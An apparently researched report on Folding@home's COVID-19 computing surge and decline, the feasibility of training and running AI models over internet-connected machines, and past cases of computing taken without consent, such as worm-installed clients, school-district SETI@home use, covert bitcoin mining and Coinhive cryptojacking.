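Outside companies supplied much of the missing server capacity. Zimmerman and colleagues thanked Avast, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Linus Tech Tips, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and VMware for helping expand the servers. Pure Storage provided a storage system for the large datasets, Seagate and Micron gave more storage, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, helped manage the data. A volunteer in Folding@home's *Questions* suggested that any cloud company that refused would have faced a public relations disaster. A covert pool's operator could not appeal publicly for servers and would have to rent them,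 steal them or pass data between the infected machines.

The university's information technology office helped run the servers. It also installed the client on many campus desktops that staff and students had left behind when they began working from home, according to Washington University's *Folding@home quickly pivots to fight COVID-19* (2021). One office could therefore enrol many computers without persuading each usual user.

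By June 2020, more than 4 million devices had run the software since the surge began, according to Washington University's *Folding@home’s fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer* (2020). That running total is about 14 times the number of graphics cards that returned work during the three days of peak activity.

### How the simulations became separate jobs

A simulation follows every atom of a protein and the water around it in steps of a few femtoseconds (10^-15 seconds). One of the first coronavirus projects that Folding@home (2020) listed on 10 March simulated the virus's main protease, an enzyme that cuts its proteins to size, in a system of 62,180 atoms. Another simulated an antibody with part of the spike protein, which attaches the virus to human cells, in a system of about 110,000 atoms.

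Left to itself, a simulated protein spends nearly all its time near its starting shape, so thousands of runs from one shape would mostly repeat one another. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore used a method called FAST to choose better starting points:

1. Run a small batch of simulations.
2. Sort all the shapes seen so far into groups, called states, and estimate how often the protein moves between them.
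3. Rank the states. A state scores well if it has the feature the scientists want, such as an open spike, or if the simulations have rarely visited it.
4. Start a new batch from the highest-ranked states, and repeat.

For the coronavirus spike, the team ran 22 batches of 22 runs, each 40 nanoseconds long, for a total of 19 microseconds. For most other proteins, it ran six batches of ten runs. The spike batches ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each batch depends on the one before, so one slow machine delays the next batch, and a volunteer may take days to return a unit or never return it. At two days per batch on volunteers' computers, the 22 batches would have taken more than six weeks.

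The team then picked a varied set of shapes from the cloud runs and sent them to the volunteers' computers as starting points for new runs. These could proceed independently, but a long run was split into successive units, each starting where the last had ended. The volunteers' computers simulated more than a millisecond of the spike's motion, nearly 60 times as much as the cloud machines.

A Markov state model joins these separate runs. Suppose the team has sorted the shapes into *n* states and counted *C_ij* moves from state *i* to state *j* within a fixed interval. The estimated probability of that move is

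*T_ij* = (*C_ij* + 1/*n*) / Σ_*k* (*C_ik* + 1/*n*)

The 1/*n* term gives a small probability, instead of zero, to moves that no run made. The long-run shares of time spent in each state, π, add up to 1 and are left unchanged by the moves, so π = π*T*.

Suppose a protein has only a closed state and an open state. In each interval, 1% of simulations that start in the closed state switch to the open state, and 20% of those that start in the open state switch to the closed one. The shares are steady when as many molecules open as close, so the open share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. No single run has to last long enough to show the protein opening and closing many times. For the spike, the team used 3,000 states.

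The method assumes that a protein's next move depends only on its current state, not on how it got there. It also cannot describe shapes that no run reached, so poorly chosen starting points can leave gaps that extra computers would fill only slowly.

### What the simulations found

The volunteers' computers generated more than 0.1 seconds of simulated motion across 36 sets of simulations, some of which covered related viruses and human proteins. The sets ranged from 196 microseconds for a human receptor to nearly 11 milliseconds for a small part of one viral protein.

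The simulated time gives a rough estimate of how much of the pool's capacity this work used. The 36 totals add up to 0.115 seconds, and the average system, weighted by simulated time, had about 78,000 atoms. If a typical card of the period could simulate 50 nanoseconds a day of a system that size, the whole dataset would take 2.3 million card-days, or about eight days for 280,000 cards running nonstop. It would take 16 days at half that speed and four at double. This is not the pool's whole output for the year, because it also ran simulations for other studies, but the main published result needed only a small part of what the peak pool could in theory have done in three months.

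The spike usually keeps the parts that bind human cells folded away, which hides them from antibodies. Earlier simulations by other groups, which ran for about 10 microseconds or less, had not captured the full opening. The volunteers' simulations did, and they showed that only one of the spike's three binding parts opens at a time, often much further than in laboratory images. The opening exposes the site where the antibody CR3022 attaches, which is buried in those images. Later laboratory work on other antibodies supported some of the other sites that the simulations showed exposed. The simulated spike of the 2003 SARS virus was open enough to bind human cells more often than that of the 2020 virus. The team saw no spike shapes that open for NL63, a milder coronavirus.

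Zimmerman and colleagues also predicted 52 cryptic pockets, hollows that appear only as a protein moves and where a drug might bind. Of these, 43 are in viral proteins and nine are in three human ones, though a few may be counted twice because some proteins appear both alone and as part of a larger complex. The main protease had one pocket beside its active site and another where two copies of the enzyme join. The team found these two again with a different set of rules for the forces between atoms, which makes them less likely to be errors in the simulation. To turn a pocket into a drug target that can be used, a chemist still has to find a molecule that fits it and is safe.

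The COVID Moonshot, an international collaboration seeking a patent-free drug against the main protease, used Folding@home's data and its volunteers' machines. The machines estimated how tightly candidate molecules would bind, a task that is easy to divide among many computers because each candidate can be a separate calculation. By 2023 the Moonshot had published compounds that blocked the enzyme in laboratory tests, and one was in preclinical development, but none had become an approved drug.

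The extra computing sped up research. Hackaday reported that results were coming back in days instead of weeks or months, so the scientists could decide sooner what to simulate next.

### The decline after 2020

After the surge, the project's website totals fell well below where they had started.

| Date | Native petaflops | x86-equivalent petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 9 | 17.9 |
| Early March 2020 | 47 | 99 |
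| 13 April 2020 | about 1,190 | about 2,400 |
| 31 October 2025 | 12.9 | 24.8 |

The 2025 total was about 1% of the April 2020 peak and about a quarter of the level just before the pandemic. In March 2023, the project had 44,197 devices and 29.8 petaflops. Over the next two and a half years, the total fell by more than half if the 29.8 petaflops were native FLOPS, or by 17% if they were x86-equivalent.

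In 2020 Folding@home's website appears to have estimated the pool's speed by multiplying the number of devices of each type by a fixed speed. If it still did so in 2025, the totals mainly reflect the number of machines, and the pool's real speed fell less than the totals did because newer cards are faster. At the speed assumed in 2020, 12.9 native petaflops corresponds to at most about 7,700 graphics cards, compared with 435,563 on 25 March 2020.

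Rosetta@home, the BOINC project that also worked on the coronavirus, shrank too. It reached about 1.7 petaflops in late March 2020. By 19 September it was down to 488 teraflops from about 55,000 active computers, and a recent count gives 69 teraflops from 23,122. A March 2023 listing gives 44,307 teraflops, an implausible 26 times the pandemic peak, and the unit was probably meant to be gigaflops. If so, Rosetta@home had fallen to 44 teraflops by then and has recovered slightly since.

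The average Rosetta@home computer also contributed less, 9 gigaflops in September 2020 and 3 in the recent count, although home computers had become faster. A shortage of jobs could explain the drop, or volunteers could have stayed attached to the project while giving most of their computers' time to other projects. More than 4.5 million computers have joined since 2005, and about one in 200 is still active.

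Other projects also have far fewer active participants than all-time members. World Community Grid's *By project* listed all-time totals of 819,837 members and 7.7 million devices in February 2026. In March 2023 the project had 57,439 active devices, which supplied 0.3 petaflops. The published figures for BOINC projects that month add up to about 13 petaflops, about half the 27 reported for December 2018. Adding Folding@home and GIMPS, the prime-number search, brings the total to roughly 35 to 50 petaflops, compared with Anderson's figure of 93 in 2018.

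MilkyWay@home, which models the galaxy, has recently lost machines slowly. Its *View breakdown by BOINC version* listed 12,299 active Windows computers in May 2025, and the project had 11,618 in June 2026, a drop of about 6%. Over that time, the number running Windows 10 or 11 rose by 550, while the number running Windows 7 or 8 fell by nearly 1,200. Those older machines had earned only about 2% of the project's recent credit in 2025, so the project lost little computing power when they left.

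### Why volunteers left

Most explanations for the decline come from people who run or follow these projects. Researchers have surveyed more than 400 active Folding@home participants, but not people who had already left. They found that the participants wanted to contribute to science and that many had friends or relatives with the diseases under study.

Kirk Pearson, who has kept a list of such projects for more than a decade, predicted in the IPS News article that many newcomers would leave once the coronavirus left the headlines. He thought people lose interest when discoveries take years, and GIMPS had found only 17 very large primes in 24 years. Part of the fall also came from people who had tried the program briefly and then dropped out of the website's 50-day count.

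Vijay Pande, the project's founder, blamed cryptocurrency for drawing away some of the enthusiasts who might otherwise have donated their graphics cards. Owners of powerful cards could earn money with them, while Folding@home offered only points. Bowman pointed to the move from desktop computers to laptops, which tend to overheat when they run at full load for hours. Before the pandemic, this shift had reduced the number of users but not the total computing, because the remaining users had more powerful machines.

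The cost of electricity probably mattered too, though its effect is hard to measure. A computer that draws an extra 200 watts day and night uses about 1,750 more kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around $260 at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and twice that at $0.30. Household electricity prices rose sharply in much of Europe in 2022. People who had joined during an emergency may have been willing to pay for a few months but not for years.

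Fading news coverage would explain why the newcomers left, but not why the pool shrank below its pre-pandemic size. Folding@home must also have lost many of its pre-2020 volunteers, or failed to replace those who left through normal turnover. Bowman had hoped that newcomers would stay to work on cancer and Ebola, and keeping only a few percent of them would have maintained the pool's old size.

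## Training and running AI models on computers joined over the internet

Folding@home could use hundreds of thousands of home computers because most of its simulations did not need one another's results. Scattered home computers can run many AI models almost as easily as they simulate proteins, but training a model on them is much harder. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training feeds the model an enormous amount of text, divided into word fragments called tokens, and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts each next token well. Running the trained model uses the fixed parameters to produce new text.

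Some large companies also plan to spread a training run across several of their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training by a community over the internet. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, illustrates the company version in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. A company can link its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables, while volunteers and intruders have to use whatever connection each machine already has.

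### Why training is hard to divide

In a data centre, each chip usually processes its own share of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors on that share. The chips average their gradients, all make the same change to the model, and start on the next batch. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. No chip can get far ahead of the others, because each batch starts from the parameters that the previous one produced.

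A gradient has one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, or 112 gigabits. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second would need about 93 minutes to send it. If the training took 100,000 updates, the uploads alone would last almost 18 years. A work unit from SETI@home's later years was 1/20,000 the size of that gradient and kept an ordinary processor busy for about two hours.

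Larger models would take even longer. The same calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 5,000 years for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, at 60 megabits a second, which Epoch considers a typical home upload speed.

Memory is a separate obstacle. Training a model requires storing its parameters, the gradient and, with the most common training method, two running averages for each parameter. With 2 bytes each for the parameters and gradient and 4 bytes for each average, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes, before counting any intermediate results. The best consumer graphics cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes. A server with eight data-centre cards can hold a full copy of such a model and train it alone for a while, but home computers have to split the model among them.

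### Synchronising rarely

Machines that can each hold a full copy don't have to share every update. With a method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, they work as follows:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy on different text for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each one subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives its total change.
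4. The machines average these changes, update the shared model and begin again.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the 7-billion-parameter example needs 200 uploads instead of 100,000, and they take 13 days instead of 18 years.

Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for decentralised training, used this method to train a model with 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that each server trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before exchanging its changes with the others. The exchange took a median of 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread over three continents, so they spent 96% of their time computing in the first case and 83% in the second. Their connections ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits a second, at least 25 times as fast as the home upload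 in the example.

Training is less effective when machines synchronise rarely, because their copies of the model drift apart as they learn from different text. The DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss with up to 500 steps between exchanges, but the loss grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight had the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5, and extends this trend to a factor of 6 for 10,000 machines. The same curve gives a factor of nearly 12 for the 280,000 graphics cards in Folding@home's peak count. Extrapolating from eight machines to 280,000 is unreliable, but a large pool would clearly waste some of its computing.

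### Sending less

Machines can also compress the data they send. Jaghouar and colleagues cut it to a quarter by storing each change to the model in 8 bits instead of 32. SparseLoCo, introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), compresses the data further by sending only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to train a model with 72 billion parameters.

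Each machine divides its list of changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest from each block. It uses 2 bits for each change's approximate size and 12 bits for its position in the block. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The machine saves the changes it did not send and adds most of their value to the next round's changes, so small changes that keep going in the same direction are eventually sent. In the 7-billion-parameter example, one upload would fall from 93 minutes to about 77 seconds.

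*Democratizing AI*, from the open-model developer Nous Research, describes a related method, DisTrO, which borrows from JPEG image compression. It converts a running average of recent gradients into a sum of wave patterns and sends only the strongest. Nous later found that sending only the sign of each wave, plus or minus, could cut the data by a further factor of three.

With compression, every machine works with an approximate update. The saved remainder also takes up as much space as the model, although Covenant's servers moved it out of the graphics cards' memory while the cards were computing. The loss in quality seems modest so far. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with a centrally trained model that used a similar amount of computing.

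The number of machines still matters, because each Covenant machine has to download every other machine's update. One compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so in a group of 20 each machine downloads about 37 gigabytes per round. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second, but at that speed the downloads would take ten minutes. The numbers would fit if the limit was 500 megabytes a second, which is eight times as fast. With 1,000 machines, each would have to download about 2 terabytes per round. A central server could average the updates first, but it would have to receive all of them, and the average of many sparse updates is much less sparse.

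### Dividing the model between home cards

Pluralis Research, a company that runs open training projects, divides the model instead. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe its system in *Agora*. For one run they cut a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, each a few layers deep, and gave each machine one stage. Each batch of text passes through all the stages in order, and the corrections come back in reverse. Because every batch needs every stage, several machines hold copies of each one in case a machine disappears.

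Each stage sends its intermediate result over the internet, 5,120 numbers per token. At 32 bits per number, a passage of 4,096 tokens comes to 671 megabits, which takes over three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. The stages have to exchange these results several times a second, so the team redesigned the model to make every layer write its output as a combination of the same 51 or so patterns. A machine then sends about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. The restriction leaves the model with fewer adjustable parameters, though it did not slow learning in the team's smaller tests.

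Machines that hold the same stage also have to stay in agreement, so they occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters. They do this in the background so that no machine has to wait. In the team's tests, training still worked when the fastest card was ten times as fast as the slowest. It worked less well when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor might need up to 186 megabits a second. For the public run they required 200, along with a round trip of no more than 80 milliseconds. That bandwidth is more than three times Epoch's figure for a typical home upload speed, so most home connections would not qualify. The requirement may ease for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the computing, which gives each machine longer to send its results.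 Once a machine met the minimum in the live run, message delay and the type of graphics card limited speed more than bandwidth did.

### The main runs

The table shows runs that trained a model from scratch. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections, so the operations column is six times the product of the two columns before it. The parameter and token counts come from the projects' reports and Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, except Consilience's token count, which comes from Lidin and colleagues.

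| Run | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Operations (10^22) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, late 2024 | 10 | 1,000 | 6 | up to 14 servers, each with eight H100 cards |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 | 1,200 | 29 | data-centre servers |
| Node0, September 2025 | 7.5 | 37 | 0.2 | home cards and cloud machines |
| Covenant-72B, reported March 2026 | 72 | 1,100 | 48 | 17 servers on average, each with at least eight B200 cards |
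| Pluralis-8B, May 2026 | 8.6 | 500 | 2.6 | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer cards, and Pluralis's own |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 | 62 | 0.5 | home cards and cloud machines |

Three of the six runs used only data-centre cards such as NVIDIA's H100 and B200. The other three, all by Pluralis, mixed home and cloud machines.

Earlier, smaller experiments relied more on home computers. In 2020 Learning@home proposed dividing a model into many small expert networks, each on a different volunteer's machine. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reviews a later run in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a job that would have taken more than three months on one server with eight V100s, an older data-centre GPU. The volunteers' machines were therefore about as fast as four such servers.

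Training INTELLECT-1 took 42 days. Thirty sponsors, both companies and individuals, supplied servers in up to eight data centres. The run began with four servers and grew to 14. Each new server had to download the current model, which took 30 to 60 minutes, while the others paused. When four of 12 servers dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. The model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. That put it between two Meta models from 2023, LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and LLaMA-13B (46.9%).

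Nous Research planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens over its Psyche network. Each participant needed a server that could train the whole model by itself. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had seen 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the plan, and scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research declared the test a success because it had shown that training at this size worked over the internet, and moved the network to several smaller runs in parallel.

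Nous Research then used Psyche, running on 24 nodes in data centres, to adapt an existing model with 36 billion parameters into Hermes 4.3. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that this version did better on a set of tests than one Nous trained in the usual way. But Nous ran the comparison itself, and the two versions used different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the model's parameters, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the network.

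Covenant-72B is the largest of these models. Anyone could join, and at least 70 participants did, but each needed hardware that few individuals own. Participants were paid through a blockchain, so new ones quickly replaced those who left. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%.

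Covenant's training took about 80 days and averaged about 70 petaflops, judging by the batch sizes and round times in the paper. Epoch AI puts the network's effective speed at 900 petaflops, which looks closer to the chips' combined peak. At 70 petaflops, about 135 data-centre cards together trained at an eighth of Folding@home's peak native speed, as estimated from Zimmerman and colleagues' device counts.

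Pluralis-8B is the best test of home hardware. Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, so one arrived or left about every 45 minutes. The run still processed about 170,000 tokens a second, and the pool did 63% as much training per unit of peak speed as a centralised H100 system. The model learned nearly as well as a centrally trained copy.

Pluralis Research supplied most of the computing itself, at least at first. Before the first test results appeared, its dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the pool's 28 petaflops of peak speed. Contributors supplied the other 8%, about 2.3 petaflops, which equals about 28 RTX 4090s, a top consumer card from 2022. The run's average speed implies a pool of about 40 petaflops. If contributors supplied all of that growth, their share would have reached about a third. Some contributors were using rented cloud machines.

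### Checking the work

Replication works less well for training than for most BOINC jobs, because rounding differences accumulate and, with DisTrO, each machine chooses what to send from its own slightly different copy of the model. Nous Research therefore compares duplicate results for similarity, and has described practical verification as an open problem. A test that is too strict rejects honest work, while a looser one could let an attacker steer the model with many small changes.

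Covenant's system tested a sample of updates by measuring how much each one improved the model on the text assigned to the participant who submitted it and on other text. It penalised anyone whose update helped more on the other text, since this suggests copying. It also scaled the updates so that no single participant could dominate the average.

Agora uses a gatekeeper service that checks each machine's memory, connection and software before admitting it, then assigns it to whichever stage is short of machines. Faulty hardware does more harm in training than it did in SETI@home, because a bad update affects everything the model learns afterwards, while a wrong result in SETI@home spoiled one work unit.

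### Reinforcement learning

Some training divides well among separate computers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and each attempt is independent of the others. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with contributors around the world.

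Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800. The nodes could use a version of the model a few updates old, so they kept working while the new one downloaded. The machines that generated attempts did about four times as much computing as those that updated the model.

Each contributor still has to download new versions of the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes, which takes 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second and does not fit in the memory of any single consumer graphics card. Storing each parameter in fewer bits would reduce both the download time and the memory needed. This method also starts from an already trained model, so a pool that used it would not have to do the initial training, which is the hardest part.

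### How far it could scale

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet at the scale of the largest models is probably feasible, but that developers using this method are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth as many operations as the leading models. They had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years.

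Epoch used three comparisons to judge whether this growth can last. The world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and some of those chips sit idle. Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion of equipment. Folding@home reached 2.43 exaflops, which over 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 operations, similar to the number used for GPT-4 and other models of its generation. From the Bitcoin and Folding@home comparisons, Epoch estimates that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times, and that longer runs would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much computing per model.

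Epoch says that growth could continue for three to six years. But a network growing twentyfold a year would reach 50 times today's total in little more than a year and 5,000 times in less than three. Epoch's figures therefore make catching up look less likely than its text suggests.

The Folding@home comparison is also too generous, because 2.43 exaflops is the x86-equivalent, 50-day figure. At its native three-day peak of 0.53 exaflops, the network would perform 4.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. A pool of GTX 980s running at the 0.34 exaflops estimated earlier, which allows for idle machines, would perform 2.9 × 10^24, a seventh of Epoch's figure.

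If the loss from rare synchronising reached a factor of 12, the pool would train a model about as well as a central run of 2.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly half of what Covenant-72B used. Newer cards would raise this figure, since an RTX 4090 has about 16 times the peak speed of a GTX 980. The estimate assumes that every volunteer's card could hold a full copy of the model, but a GTX 980 has only 4 gigabytes of memory.

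The other two comparisons are with AI chips in data centres and Bitcoin equipment in mining halls, not with home computers. Bitcoin equipment can't train a model, but Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will buy if a network pays them.

### Running a finished model

Running a model needs far less communication than training one. If the whole model fits in one machine's memory, the machine downloads it once, then receives questions and returns answers, each a few kilobytes of text. The jobs are as independent as SETI@home's work units, so a slow or missing machine delays only its own jobs.

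A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, or 3.5 gigabytes if the operator rounds each parameter to 4 bits, with some loss of quality. Nous designed the 40-billion-parameter Consilience to run on a single RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020 with 24 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 20 gigabytes. The card must read the whole model from memory to produce each token. An RTX 3090 reads 936 gigabytes a second, so it could write a single text at no more than about 47 tokens a second.

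Delivering the model to a large pool is the main burden on the network. Sending 20 gigabytes to each of 100,000 computers would generate two petabytes of traffic, which would take five years to send over the 100-megabit link that SETI@home filled. An operator would have to let the machines pass the file to one another or use an open model that they can download from a public site.

A model too large for one machine has to be split across several, which makes it run slowly. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). *Petals* (2022) introduced a system of the same name that lets volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The software picks the chain of machines it expects to run all the layers fastest, and each new token must pass through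 the whole chain before the next can begin.

*An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025) reports that BLOOM runs on consumer graphics cards at about one step, or one token, a second. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take five minutes and a 100,000-token task would take 28 hours.

Faster cards would not help much. Fifteen cards with 24 gigabytes each could just hold BLOOM, and if each hop between them took 50 milliseconds, the hops alone would take three-quarters of a second per token. Splitting the model is still faster than running it on one home computer, which would have to load the layers in turn from its main memory or disk. Copying all 350 gigabytes to a graphics card at 25 gigabytes a second would take 14 seconds for every token.

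A chain of machines can work on many texts at once, because each machine can start on the next text as soon as it passes on the previous one. The pool can therefore produce a fair amount of text in total, even though each text grows slowly. Prime Intellect split models this way in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data, where nobody was waiting for a particular answer.

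## Computing taken without consent: unauthorised clients and hidden mining

Anyone who controls other people's computers can install a volunteer project's client on them and collect the credit. People did this with distributed.net and SETI@home software between 2000 and 2009. These cases are the closest comparison to the volunteer pools because the programs and the jobs were the same. Later operators mostly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which they could sell. Their earnings are evidence of how much work the machines did, not just how many there were.

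### Volunteer clients on other people's computers

By February 2001, distributed.net's volunteers had spent just over three years trying to break a 64-bit cipher by testing every possible key, and had tested about 40% of them. RSA Labs, which set the challenge, offered $10,000 for the correct key, with at least $1,000 going to the individual winner. In autumn 2000, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) began installing distributed.net's client on Windows computers, according to *The W32.HLLW.Bymer Worm* (Bartolick, 2001). Each copy of the client ran under the name of a contest participant.

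Reports of the worm became much more frequent in December, and the antivirus company Symantec listed it as a top threat but rated its damage as low. Bartolick gives no count of infected computers, but reports that 283,747 people had taken part in the contest openly. On a test machine that security researchers had deliberately left unprotected, rival versions of the worm kept replacing one participant's name with another's.

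Antivirus companies responded within hours of the first reports. Their products did not necessarily remove distributed.net's client, because it was legitimate software, so owners had to do most of the cleanup by hand. The project permanently banned the participants responsible and their teams, and made them ineligible for the prize. This removed the motive for stealing computing, since the work had no value outside the contest. An operator with a private server and a use for the results would not face that penalty.

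David McOwen, a systems administrator at DeKalb Technical College in Georgia, connected some of the college's computers to distributed.net. According to the Georgia Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* (2002), he pleaded guilty to eight felony counts, seven of computer trespass and one of computer theft. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation on each count, $2,100 in restitution and 80 hours of community service away from any computer. The announcement omits how many machines he used and for how long. He had faced the possibility of prison, according to Bonisteel's *Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case* (2002).

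The state at one point put the cost at $415,000 but backed away from that figure before the plea, according to a report circulated by the mailing list Information Security News. The restitution was about half of 1% of that amount. Much of the case concerned whether McOwen had permission. The state argued that the college's written rules forbade staff to install unauthorised software, while McOwen said college officials had allowed it.

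The largest of these cases lasted nine years. The information technology director of the Higley Unified School District in Arizona installed SETI@home on the district's computers in 2000, according to the Associated Press (2009). The magazine Governing reports that about 5,000 computers were involved and that he had become famous among SETI@home's volunteers, who knew him only as "NEZ". In October 2009, after an investigation into suspicious activity, the district gave him notice of termination, and he resigned.

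The article in Governing gives the administrator's total as 575 million "hours", but 5,000 computers running nonstop for nine years would supply only 394 million. The figure is almost certainly BOINC credit. At 200 credits per day for a 1-gigaflop computer, it equals an average of 0.9 teraflops over nine years, or about 1.8 teraflops if the credit dates only from SETI@home's move to BOINC in 2005. SETI@home's whole pool ran at about 100 teraflops in 2006, so he may have supplied 1% or 2% of it. The 5,000 machines probably never all worked at once, since the project's largest user in February 2006 had 2,987 computers.

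District officials said the program had slowed their system and disrupted the use of technology in classrooms. If 5,000 computers each finished a work unit in SETI@home's median time of about two hours and 17 minutes, together they would have downloaded about 3.4 megabits a second. That could crowd a slow school connection but would hardly affect a fast one.

Gersema (2009), in *Gilbert man loses job in case tied to alien-search software*, reports that the school district put its losses at $1.2 million to $1.6 million, including energy and equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *School IT director loses job over space alien hunt* adds the district's claim that 2,300 processors had burned out early. Korpela, SETI@home's project scientist, replied that he knew of no study showing that full use makes a processor fail sooner if it stays within its normal temperature range. Electricity alone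 could account for much of the total. If 3,000 to 5,000 computers each drew an extra 40 watts for 60% of nine years, they would have used $570,000 to $950,000 of electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

The allegations against the director concerned network security and district equipment that police found at his home, as well as the software. The police were still investigating when the newspapers reported his resignation. His pool had lasted because he was responsible for looking after the computers. Washington University's technology office had the same kind of access to computers in 2020, but it had the university's permission.

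### Mining on gamers' graphics cards

Cryptocurrency mining can be divided among home computers as easily as SETI@home's search. Miners repeatedly run a batch of recent transactions through a scrambling function, called a hash, until one result meets a target. The successful miner receives new coins. Each attempt is independent, so miners' expected earnings are proportional to the number of hashes they compute per second.

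E-Sports Entertainment, or ESEA, ran servers for games such as Counter-Strike and charged players $6.95 a month. Subscribers had to install an anti-cheating program with full administrative access to their computers. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's *E Sports Complaint Consent Judgment*, a company engineer used this program to mine bitcoins on players' graphics cards from at least 12 to 30 April 2013. Fox News' *nj settles bitcoin case vs online video gaming co* reports that the state counted about 14,000 affected computers and that the engineer sold the coins for about $3,500.

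That is 25 cents per computer, or about 1.3 cents a day. In April 2013 a bitcoin sold for roughly $120, miners together received about 3,600 new coins a day, and the network computed around 60 trillion hashes a second. The engineer earned 29 of the roughly 68,400 coins issued over the 19 days, which corresponds to about 25 billion hashes a second. Gaming cards of the time each computed between 100 million and 600 million hashes a second, so the work equalled that of only 40 to 250 cards running nonstop.

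Such a small output from 14,000 computers has several possible explanations. The mining ran only while players were away from their machines, and many of the machines may have been switched off then. The code may have reached some computers only near the end, or the engineer may have earned coins that the state did not find.

The mining apparently ended in May, after a subscriber discovered it, according to Help Net Security's *E-sports to pay $1M to settle covert Bitcoin mining complaint*. In November the company agreed to a $1 million settlement without admitting wrongdoing. It had to pay $325,000, 93 times what the mining had earned. The other $675,000 was suspended on condition that the company followed the settlement's terms for ten years, which included independent privacy audits throughout that period. The company disputed the state's account and said it had fired the employee responsible.

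### Coinhive: mining in web browsers

By the time ESEA's players were mining, specialised chips were starting to make home computers useless for mining Bitcoin. Monero, a cryptocurrency that appeared in 2014, used a hash that needs fast memory as well as arithmetic, so ordinary processors could still compete. In September 2017 the company Coinhive began offering website owners a script that mined Monero on their visitors' processors for as long as the page was open. Coinhive kept 30% of the coins.

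Some sites told their visitors about the mining, but many did not. Intruders also added the script to other people's sites. Using someone's machine to mine without permission became known as cryptojacking. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) counted 30,611 websites with Coinhive's script in December 2017. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018) found a mining script on about one in 500 of the million most popular sites.

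The number of sites is a poor measure of how much computing their visitors supplied. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (2018) describes a way to measure it. Coinhive's servers sent out puzzles based on the blocks of transactions they wanted to add to Monero's public ledger. The researchers collected these puzzles every half-second for four weeks and checked them against the blocks that later appeared in the ledger. Coinhive mined about 8.5 of the 720 blocks added each day, or 1.18%.

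Visitors could notice the load. In *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020) opened one mining site on a test computer and saw the processor's temperature rise from 47°C to 85°C as its clock speed tripled. They also cite a study in which mining cut a computer's performance by up to 57%. The mining ended when the visitor closed the page, and there was nothing to find or remove. The pool therefore needed a constant supply of visitors, and many of the sites they examined offered free films, which hold people's attention for hours.

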